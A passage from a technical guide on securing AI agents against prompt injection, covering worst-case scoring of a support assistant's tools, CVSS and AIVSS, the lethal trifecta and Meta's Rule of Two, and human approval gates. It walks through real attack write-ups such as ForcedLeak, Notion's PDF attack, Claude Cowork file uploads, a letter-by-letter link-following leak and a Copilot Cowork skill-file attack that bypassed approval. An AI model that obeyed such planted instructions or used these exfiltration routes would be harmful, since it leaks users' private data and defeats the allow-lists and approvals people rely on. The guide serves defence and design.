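| Refunds | A ticket leads the model to issue refunds, and the payment system pays them | Everything the payment system will pay out, with no cap | The company must recover the money from the recipients; refunds of ordinary size may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts | Critical |
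| Email | A ticket leads the model to send fraudulent messages from the company's own address | Anyone with an email address; no fixed limit on what recipients lose | The company cannot recall the messages, and learns of them when recipients complain | Critical |
| Order data | A ticket leads the model to look up other merchants' orders and include them in a reply or an email | Shoppers at all 400 merchants | The company cannot retrieve the data, and the lookups resemble normal work | Critical |
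| API key | A ticket leads the model to print the key in a reply, and the attacker then uses it directly | Everything the key allows | The company can revoke the key but may be unable to undo earlier use, which resembles the assistant's own activity | Critical |

No path includes an independent decision, so the application as a whole is critical. The table also indicates whether a repair would work. For example, removing the email tool would not protect the order data, because the attacker who submitted the ticket also receives the reply.

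The API key differs from the rest because an attacker who has it no longer needs the assistant. They can call the outside service directly, bypassing any refund cap or approval step in the company's application code. The level is based on the assumption that the key allows something harmful. It would drop to low if the key could only fetch public exchange rates and the company could absorb the cost of someone else using it. Many companies would have to look up what their key allows, which is a reason to do this scoring.

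An attacker can also combine paths. A fraudulent email is more convincing if it quotes the recipient's real order, so a leak of order data makes the email tool more dangerous. The company should record a combined path under each of its parts, because a control on any one of them may block it.

### Scores that include likelihood

Security teams already have a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. According to its specification, the base score, like the procedure above, assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across the environments where the software runs. Other metrics then adjust the score for the current threat and the user's own environment.

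FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone. The security vendor Rapid7 (2023) explains that a score that includes the threat and environmental metrics comes much closer to measuring risk. Even the base score partly reflects how easy an attack is, because it depends on whether the attacker needs an account or another person's help.

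A bigger difference is that CVSS rates flaws rather than permissions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) mentions a flaw rated 9.6 in software for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The base score is the same whether the agent using the software reads a public calendar or pays salaries. Users can correct for this with the environmental metrics, but must fill those in themselves. The support assistant's uncapped refund tool would probably never receive a CVSS score, because it works as its developers designed it.

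OWASP is developing a scale for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which takes a CVSS score and adds to it. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March 2026. The security vendor Spektion gives 0.8 as the version in mid-2026 and calls the system early-stage. The formula is:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

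- *B* is the CVSS base score.
- *F* is the sum of ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory across sessions. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1.
- *T* is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit.
- *M* is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

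In an example from OWASP, an attacker gradually shifts a long-running assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a base score of only 2.1. With *F* at 6.5, *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1.00, the score becomes 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 7.1, which raises the flaw's rating from low to high. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. Similar reasoning underlies the maximum completed effect.

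However, the way the formula treats likelihood should worry a designer, because it can give very different situations the same score. If nobody had reported an exploit in this example, *T* would be 0.50 and the score would fall to 4.7. If an exploit existed but the company had strong, validated mitigations, *M* would be 0.67 and the score would also be 4.7. In the first situation, a published exploit could raise the score overnight.

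Even strong mitigation lowers the score by at most a third, a limit OWASP describes as provisional and open to review. Adding a control can also lower the base score or the ratings for some of the agent's features, but the mitigation factor itself is the same whether refunds are capped at $20 or $20,000.

The rubric for the ten features is sometimes hard to apply. On the identity feature, an agent with a fixed service account scores 0, while one that can assume roles or cross tenant boundaries dynamically scores 1. The support assistant has a fixed service account with access to every tenant, so an assessor could defend either score.

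Scores of this kind help a team with hundreds of known flaws decide which to repair first. They are less useful for deciding whether an assistant should be able to issue refunds at all. OWASP tells assessors not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, meaning the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10.

### Objections to scoring the worst case

The scale would be of little use if it rated every capable agent as critical, and OWASP's own examples lend this concern some support. Of its ten worked examples, seven score as critical under AIVSS and the rest as high, although only three of the ten had critical base scores. However, the examples illustrate OWASP's core risks and assume weak or no mitigation, so they are not a fair sample of ordinary applications.

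The maximum completed effect is less prone to this problem, because controls can reduce it without making the agent less capable. OpenAI describes a coding agent that can inspect a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft of a proposed change. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. Dependency and repository policies block both changes, and the agent is not authorized to merge its own work. It may waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production. This agent would score low if network rules also kept the private code from leaving.

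Other agents will stay critical because their job is to take irreversible actions that nobody has time to check. The company then knows that it is relying on the model's resistance to manipulation, and can decide whether the job is worth that risk.

A valid objection to worst-case scoring is that it ignores likelihood. A company with 30 critical paths cannot repair them all at once, and likelihood is a reasonable guide to which ones to repair first. It makes sense to start with a path that begins at a public ticket form and leave for later one that only a supplier under contract could use.

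Using likelihood to lower a path's level is riskier, because the estimates quickly go out of date. Help Net Security compares two editions of an OWASP report on agent security. The 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition has disclosed flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. A likelihood estimate based on the incidents known in 2025 would have been too low within a year.

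The current record is hard to interpret too. Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's 2026 list, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that known incidents are limited. Practitioners may overrate the danger, or few victims may notice an attack and report it.

The procedure does reflect one aspect of likelihood, because it covers only paths that start from low-trust content. An application that reads nothing an outsider could have written has no such paths. Its model can still make mistakes, as the invoice agent did, so the company should also ask what harm each write could cause without an attacker.

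A more serious difficulty is that designers cannot list every path. Chu points out that agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised. The number of combinations grows quickly, and four tools with up to five calls already allow 1,364 sequences.

A designer who assumes the model is manipulated can pair each source it reads with each way it can act, without listing every sequence of calls. This is enough because an attacker can have the model make its calls in any order, so anything it can read may end up at any destination it can reach. The support assistant reads tickets, order records and its system prompt, and it acts through replies, emails and refunds. That makes nine pairs, which one person could review in an afternoon.

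Pairing still fails if the inventory is wrong. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool that kept a list of commands it would run without asking. An attacker could poison the environment in which the commands ran, so that an approved command such as `git branch` delivered hostile code. The list made the attack easier, and a designer would almost certainly have entered `git branch` in the inventory as harmless. Testing may also miss such gaps, since Chu found no benchmark for attacks that unfold across several sessions. A score is therefore a lower bound on the worst effect, because an application with a low score may still have a serious path that nobody has found.

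### When to score again

OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or an execution environment that could change its impact. A new tool can matter more in combination with the agent's existing access than by itself. If the company gave the support assistant a tool for fetching web pages, the tool would bring in low-trust content and open another way for order data to leave, even though the company might regard it as a harmless read. Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two" are rules of thumb about such combinations.

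Tools can also change after the company has approved them. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and recommends blocking new functions until the responsible person has reviewed them. Help Net Security reports that the publisher of a package called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before deliberately adding a single line that sent data out. A company that scored the package only when it installed one of the clean versions would have missed the change.

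Removing or loosening a control also requires a new score, even if the tools stay the same. Replacing the model does not, because no step of the procedure depends on how well the model resists manipulation. The exception is a new model that comes with tools running on the provider's servers, because those tools add to what the model can reach.

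## Dangerous combinations of access and the routes by which data leaves

A developer who is about to connect another tool can use Willison's lethal trifecta or Meta's Agents Rule of Two as a quicker check than scoring every path. With either, the developer checks which kinds of access the model has at the same time, because permissions that do little harm separately can be dangerous together.

### The lethal trifecta

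Willison introduced the lethal trifecta in June 2025. An agent has it when it combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

If a model reads content that an attacker can write, has access to private data, and can send data outside the application, the attacker can plant instructions in the content, have the model collect the private data, and receive the result. If any of the three conditions is missing, this attack fails, however thoroughly the attacker has manipulated the model.

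A single product can supply all three. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack from May 2025 on the official connector between language models and GitHub, a site where developers store code. Researchers put instructions for the model in a comment on a user's public project. When the user asked the model to look at the comments, it followed the instructions and published a proposed change that listed the user's private projects. The connector gave the model access to the hostile comment, the private projects and a public place to post.

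Willison thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three capabilities, and that external communication is generally the easiest to restrict. That restriction suits a personal assistant better than a public support desk, whose replies go to people who may be attacking it.

Some people use the term for other combinations. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), the security firm CodeIntegrity applied it to language-model agents with access to tools and long-term memory. A developer who used that definition might approve an agent that reads a mailbox and fetches web pages but has no memory, even though that agent is exposed under Willison's definition.

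The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to get a refund or delete a company's records doesn't need the model to send out private data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers these attacks as well. The name comes from a rule for developers of Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is built. They may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

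- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that if a task requires all three without a fresh context window, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check.

The Rule of Two goes beyond the trifecta by also counting changes of state and access to sensitive systems. For example, an agent that reads public tickets and can delete production records, but cannot send data out, has all three of Meta's properties without having the trifecta.

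Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta offers three ways to prevent this, each removing one property.

In the BC configuration, Email-Bot reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context window. The filter must also cover messages already in the inbox. The inbox is private and strangers wrote much of it, so a bot that can read all of it has both A and B. Even a good filter will let through a hostile message that a friend forwards. BC seems more practical for another of Meta's examples, an agent that writes and runs code on internal systems, because software can filter each of its sources by author.

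In the AC configuration, the bot can read input from any source and send messages freely, but it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment. This protects the user, but the bot can no longer manage the user's real inbox.

The AB configuration keeps most of the bot's usefulness. The bot can read everything, but it can send new email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The list of trusted recipients is the stronger restriction, because code can enforce it every time, while a person may approve a bad draft. Meta's claim that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of risks therefore holds for the list but not for human review.

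An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts in AC, searching the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate externally. The switch must be one-way because the context window still contains the web pages and now also contains internal data. If the agent could communicate externally again, a hostile page it read early in the session could cause it to send that data to the page's author.

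Meta mentions only disabling communication, but property C also includes changing state. The agent should also lose its write access to internal systems, since the same hostile page could otherwise cause it to alter or delete records there.

Starting a new session clears the context window but not the text that the agent saved elsewhere. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary on Meta's post, raises the question of whether changing state includes changing the agent's internal state. It should, at least when a later session can read what the agent saved, because hostile text could then enter a session that supposedly contains no untrustworthy input.

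Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it. The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious effects of prompt injection such as false information in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to suit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For these, Meta is researching oversight by other agents, which would be an advisory check if the overseeing model could read the same hostile text.

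### An agent with nothing private to steal

Suppose the company removes the support assistant's order data, refund tool and API key, so that it can only read tickets and send email. An attacker could still use it to send fraudulent messages from the company's own address to anyone, which the scoring procedure rates as critical. The design doesn't meet the conditions of the trifecta, which is correct as far as data theft goes. The Rule of Two also seems to permit it, because the assistant has A and C but no private data.

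Willison (2025) made the same criticism in general terms in *New prompt injection papers*. He liked the Rule of Two a lot, but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". That combination can cause harm without any private data, but he noted that making an exception for it would undermine the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but not to or with any system that matters to the user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also replaced the word "safe" in its diagram with "lower risk".

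On Ayzenberg's reading, the company's mail server is a sensitive system because recipients trust messages that come from it. The stripped-down assistant therefore has all three properties and needs supervision. This is right, but a developer who thinks email is harmless will wrongly conclude that B doesn't apply. The safest way to decide B is to ask what the worst write to each system would do, so the developer still has to do the scoring. The Rule of Two is useful for rejecting a design quickly, but much less useful for showing that one is safe.

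David C recommends a privilege-drop rule, which limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's ticket may not send email in the company's name, because the stranger may not. This is the right result, and it doesn't require classifying the mail server.

David C doesn't discuss context windows that contain text from several authors. The natural extension is that the model may do only what every author is allowed to do. If it reads a merchant's ticket and then a shopper's delivery note, it loses any privilege that the shopper lacks, and it cannot safely regain that privilege until a new session starts. Software would have to track who wrote each piece of text, for instance with labels that follow the data through the application. Authorship can be hard to establish, as when a colleague forwards a message from a stranger.

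The privilege-drop rule is also stricter than Meta's. Meta's AB configuration lets Email-Bot read a stranger's message and keep searching the user's inbox, as long as it cannot send what it finds to the stranger. Under the privilege-drop rule, Email-Bot would be limited to the stranger's privileges and would have to stop searching. It could still summarise the message for the user, but a reply that drew on earlier emails would need a separate session in which the model never saw the stranger's text.

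### How a read-only request carries data out

An outbound channel is any route by which information in the context window can reach an outsider. Email is an obvious example, but a web page request is easier to overlook because the application appears only to be receiving data.

To fetch a page, software sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and part of the address can be arbitrary text. The address of a parcel-tracking page might end in `/track?order=1001`, where `1001` identifies the order to display. If the server belongs to an attacker, a manipulated model can put a customer's phone number in place of the order number. The server records the address in its log, where the attacker can read the phone number. This works even if the server sends nothing back.

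A developer who sorts tools into reads and writes should count a web fetch as a write whenever the model can influence the address, because the fetch sends data outside the application even though it changes no stored data.

Images create the same channel without a tool call. If the model's answer refers to an image on an outside server, the user's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, and the image's address can contain private data. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it.

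Writing to a database can also leak data if an outsider can read what was written. Willison describes a demonstration with Supabase, a database service, in which a coding assistant with full access to a database read customers' support tickets. An attacker could submit a ticket that makes the assistant copy private access tokens into the ticket's thread, where the attacker would see them. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database closes this route without any change to its web access.

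Willison lists published attacks of this general kind on more than a dozen products, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route out. A common way to do this is with an allow-list, where software blocks every destination not on a list of permitted ones, whatever the model requests. The check is deterministic, but data can still leave if the list includes a destination it shouldn't or if a permitted destination can pass data on.

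### Four rules that failed

**Salesforce, September 2025.** Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets staff ask an AI agent about them. In an attack named ForcedLeak, the security firm Noma planted instructions in a public sales enquiry form. When an employee later asked about the enquiry, the agent collected information about other potential customers and put it in the address of an image.

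Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which domains a page may load content from, blocked images from untrusted sources. But one domain on the list had expired, and according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, anyone could buy it for $5. The researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. The browser still allowed requests to the domain because the list identified it by name, regardless of who owned it.

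The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the restriction took effect on 8 September, and administrators had to list every external domain their agents needed or risk interrupting the service. These changes fixed this vulnerability, but administrators' lists can go out of date in the same way, so someone has to keep checking who owns each domain.

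**Notion, September 2025.** Version 3.0 of Notion, a workspace for documents and databases, added agents that could search the web. CodeIntegrity hid instructions in a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. When a user asked for a summary, the agent read confidential client data and passed it to the search tool as part of a web address.

The access control in place here determined which documents each user could open, but not where data went after an authorised read. It did not help because the user was entitled to see the client data and the agent worked with that user's access. The search tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms, so it could also send data out.

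The Decoder reports that Notion responded by improving its detection of injected text and requiring users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it. Administrators can set policies for such links or switch off web access entirely. Switching off web access is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on a detector or a user's attention. Willison had proposed a smaller change to stop the search tool from accepting web addresses, which would have closed the route used in the demonstration and left ordinary searches available.

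Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks on a user's own files. By default, it could send web traffic only to approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how an attacker could use that domain to steal files. Instructions hidden in a document made the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic with the attacker's API key, and the attacker could then retrieve them from the account that the key belonged to.

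The list failed because it approved a domain on which anyone can open an account and store files, so the attacker could use their own credential instead of stealing one. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that the attack required no human approval, and that the manipulation also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Removing the domain might have broken the product. Accepting uploads only with the user's own key would have blocked this attack and kept the domain available.

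It is unclear how completely Anthropic fixed the vulnerability. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that the company acknowledged the risk and was deploying updates to restrict file access. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* says a partial update came out in mid-February, but it is a personal blog post and weak evidence of the product's state.

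Allowed domains have created the same weakness in other products. Willison reports that the default list of allowed domains for a browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding product, included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an approved Microsoft domain hosted a page that forwarded requests to any other address. Before approving a domain, a company therefore has to check both who owns it and whether an outsider could collect data through it.

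**Claude's web fetch tool, July 2026.** The consumer version of Claude can draw on memories of past conversations and fetch web pages. As a safeguard, Anthropic let the tool open an address only if the user had typed it, the search tool had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. The model could not compose its own addresses. This rule blocks the simple form of the attack, because an attacker who writes an address in advance can't include private data that they don't yet know.

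Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, got around the rule by preparing a page of links on his site, one for each letter of the alphabet, with each link leading to another such page. The model spelled out the answer to a question by following the links, and the server logged each choice. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

The model's choice of which address to request revealed private data, even though no single address contained any. One choice among 26 equally likely links, one for each letter, reveals log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so an eight-letter surname takes eight requests. The weakness was visible in the published rule, since Anthropic's September 2025 documentation for a similar developer tool already permitted addresses from earlier fetches and included a warning that some risk remained.

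Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links found on fetched pages. This makes the tool less useful for research, where much of the work is following links. In principle, an attacker with two pages in the same search results could still learn something from which one the model opened, but only one bit. Extracting data this way would be slow, and the attacker would have to get both pages into the results.

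### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a more drastic approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that closes many outbound channels at once. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's controlled network, so an address containing private data never reaches an attacker's server. This would also stop an attack that spells out data through a choice of links, because the attacker's server would receive no requests to log. For similar reasons, ChatGPT doesn't retrieve images from the web or download files, and code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network. Deep research, which compiles reports from many web sources, and agent mode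 are off. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to connected services and write actions in apps. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* notes that connectors can still use data that ChatGPT has already synchronised.

The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, is frank about what remains open:

- Hostile instructions can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file and distort the answer.
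- The setting does not change ChatGPT's memory or the user's ability to share a conversation.
- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps its network access.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, apps remain available if an administrator enables them.

OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't leave. It lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Users of personal accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat. They may be most tempted to do so when a task needs the web, possibly with a hostile document already in the conversation.

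In its guidance for administrators, OpenAI ranks the risk of app actions partly by who could see their effects. It advises against any action in an untrusted app, and against writes in a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. By this test, commenting on a public ticket is riskier than commenting in a private notebook, even in the same app. The test applies equally well outside ChatGPT, and would have revealed the Supabase problem.

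Lockdown Mode protects users but leaves them with old or missing search results and without some of ChatGPT's most capable features. Personal accounts also lose the finance and shopping-agent features. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode and intends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

Willison welcomes Lockdown Mode's design because its limits are deterministic and aren't evaluated by an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the mode a band-aid rather than a fix for prompt injection, which is accurate because the model remains as easy to manipulate as before. The mode still helps users who mainly worry about a confidential file leaving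 the conversation, because a manipulated model has fewer ways to send it.

### Limiting the support assistant's email

The support assistant has the lethal trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. The company can't keep out strangers' text, because anyone may submit a ticket, and it can't disable communication, because the assistant has to answer. But it can stop the model from choosing who receives an email.

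The company therefore removes the recipient's address from the email tool's arguments. The model writes the message, and application code sends it to the person who opened the ticket. The address must be checked first because it came from a public form, where an attacker could enter a victim's address and have the assistant write to the victim. The application sends email only to an address already on file for the order, or to one whose owner has clicked a link in a confirmation message with fixed text.

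An email can leak data through its contents even when the recipient is fixed. The company therefore also sends all email as plain text, because Microsoft's Copilot Cowork leaked data through images in messages to the user's own inbox. Application code removes any web address the model writes, since many mail programs would turn it into a link. Where a message needs a link, the code adds one from a short list of pages on the company's own domain. The list excludes merchants' domains because some of the 400 merchants will go out of business and let their domains expire. Anyone could then buy those domains, which is how Salesforce's rule was defeated.

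| Email tool | Worst path before an independent decision | People exposed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | A ticket leads the model to send fraudulent messages from the company's own address | Anyone with an email address | Critical |
| With fixed recipients and no outside links | Hostile text in an order record leads the model to send a fraudulent message to whoever opened the current ticket | People with tickets that the assistant is handling | Critical |

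An attacker who submits a ticket can now send email only to an address they control. An attacker who leaves hostile text in a delivery note can still reach other people, for example by having the assistant ask a shopper to call a fake support line. Far fewer people are exposed, but the company can't recall such a message, and the damage could extend beyond one merchant as long as the service account reads every merchant's orders. The level therefore stays at critical.

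The order data is no better protected than before, because an attacker who confirms their own address is a permitted recipient.

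## Human approval of writes

The support assistant's emails now have a fixed recipient, but it can still send a shopper a fraudulent message and refund any amount. The company could put both actions behind an approval gate, which holds a write until a person accepts it. A gate helps only if it covers the right tool calls and the person has a realistic chance of noticing a bad one.

### Hard cases

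A refund is obviously a write. Calls that save drafts, memories or files, or send messages to oneself, are easier to misjudge because most of the harm comes later.

Saving a draft changes stored state, so it is a write, but it rarely needs approval because a person still has to press "send". That changes if other software acts on the draft. For example, if a scheduled job sends everything in a shared folder, saving a file there amounts to sending it.

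Storing a memory can do more harm than saving a draft, because a later session may treat the text as instructions. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for a user's email, files and chats, automatically loads instruction files called skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) points out that anyone who can write to a user's OneDrive can plant a skill that applies in every later session. Saving a file in that folder should therefore count as changing the agent's instructions.

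When an agent edits a file that will run later, the edit and the run can each look harmless even if together they are dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent rewrote the script earlier without approval, the user is authorising code that nobody has reviewed.

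Automated reviewers can have the same gap. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, many risky changes in a stress test escaped auto mode's classifier because the agent made them by editing files.

In each of these cases, the designer can ask what will happen to the stored data before a person next makes a decision about it. If software will send the data, run it or give it to a model as instructions, a person should either approve the save or see the full content before that happens.

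### A message to the user's own inbox

An email to oneself looks about as safe as a draft. Microsoft states that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams, its chat application. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported an exception. When the recipient was the user, Cowork sent the message immediately, and users had no setting to change this. An attacker could exploit the exception as follows:

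1. The user uploads a skill file found online. Five of its 81 lines are the attacker's instructions.
2. The user asks what they worked on that week, and Cowork loads the skill.
3. The instructions claim that a service can create previews of documents. Cowork obtains download links to the user's files, which work for anyone who has them, and puts the links into the addresses of images on the attacker's server.
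4. Cowork posts its summary to the user in Teams without asking.
5. The user opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the attacker receives the links.

The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when the testers selected Claude Opus 4.7, which collected more documents than the model Cowork chose automatically. Users could not have caught the attack by watching, because Cowork's record of its actions never showed the message's content.

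Requiring approval might not have been enough. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork shows a preview of an email or Teams message when it asks for approval. If the preview displayed the message as the recipient would see it, the user would have seen a summary and some pictures, but not the image URLs. If the preview loaded the images, it would have leaked the links before the user decided whether to approve the message. Blocking external images in messages is a better fix because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

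### Reversibility and who bears the loss

Cowork's exception probably seemed reasonable because the message went to nobody else. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* lists actions that a user must explicitly approve, which include actions that involve other people (such as sending messages), payments, sending personal information to outside websites, deleting files and changing account settings. The list is sensible, but it sorts actions by what they appear to do, and a message to oneself also involves another person if it discloses files to a stranger.

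It is safer to sort writes by their worst effect, and to ask whether the company can undo that effect and who bears the loss if it can't.

| | The company bears the loss | Someone else bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **The company can undo the effect** | A wrong label on a ticket. No approval needed. | A merchant's shop taken offline by mistake. Approval needed if an hour offline would do real damage. |
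| **The company cannot undo the effect** | A payment to a fraudster. Approval needed above a sum the company has agreed to risk. | A shopper's address sent to a stranger. Approval needed every time, unless the company can remove the ability altogether. |

The columns matter because a company may risk its own money but should not accept a risk on a shopper's behalf. Anthropic grades harmful actions by its coding agent on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 is irreversible and company-wide, such as leaking all of a company's source code. The scale does not record who bears the harm, an omission that matters less for a developer working alone than for a company with customers.

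Whether an action is reversible depends on the surrounding system as well as on the tool. Deleting a file does much less harm if there is a backup, but a backup that the agent can also delete should not count. Reviewers often can't tell whether a safe backup exists. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give coding agents. Most of those asked (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, so that people know when to take this extra care.

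### What makes an approval an independent decision

A manipulated model can do only what it can complete before the next independent decision. A person's click on "Approve" counts as such a decision only if that person could have discovered the problem and prevented the effect.

Approval therefore has to come before the effect, but it can also come too early. Cowork may ask for approvals when a user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can later run unattended. The user then approves a kind of action, such as a weekly message, before its content exists and before the agent has read any hostile text that might influence it. Cowork's "Don't ask again" option has a similar weakness, since it allows similar actions for the rest of a conversation. PromptArmor advises organisations to prohibit this option for writes.

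The approval must also apply only to the exact recipient, amount and content that the reviewer saw, and the application should ask again if any of them changes. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, tested whether Claude Code keeps to what a person has approved when no attacker is involved. In one scenario, the user had approved the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which records a set of changes to a project. The project contained a hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit, which added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the user had not chosen to include. Wang planted the hook, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary projects.

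Wang also built a token that ties an approval to details such as the agent, session, tool and arguments. It stopped a subordinate agent from using an approval given to the main one, but it would have blocked only one of the nine bad commits, because in the other eight the command was exactly what the user had approved. Binding an approval to the text of a command is not enough when the text doesn't determine the effect. Refunds and emails are easier because the application can store the amount and recipient that the reviewer accepted and execute that stored request, so little can differ from what was approved.

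The application, not the model, should write what the reviewer sees, because a manipulated model would describe a fraudulent refund as a routine correction. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a refund, application code can take the order total, earlier refunds and the recipient from the database. The screen should omit the model's own explanation or at least mark it as unverified.

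Even an accurate approval screen can't protect the reviewer from every false statement, because the reviewer may need to read the ticket and a scammer can lie in it. However, the attacker can no longer rely on hidden instructions, and the company faces ordinary fraud, which support staff have some experience recognising.

Finally, the reviewer needs enough knowledge and time to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

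Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers approval requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
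| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw more information clearly made fewer mistakes. The benefit of organising it better is less certain, because after adjustment the difference between the last two screens could be zero. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, though real staff might do better because the volunteers were unpaid and had no stake in the outcome. Volunteers with that screen also took twice as long as those with the short description, so a company that wants careful approvals has to pay for more staff time.

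### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people refuse dangerous requests, along with the evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

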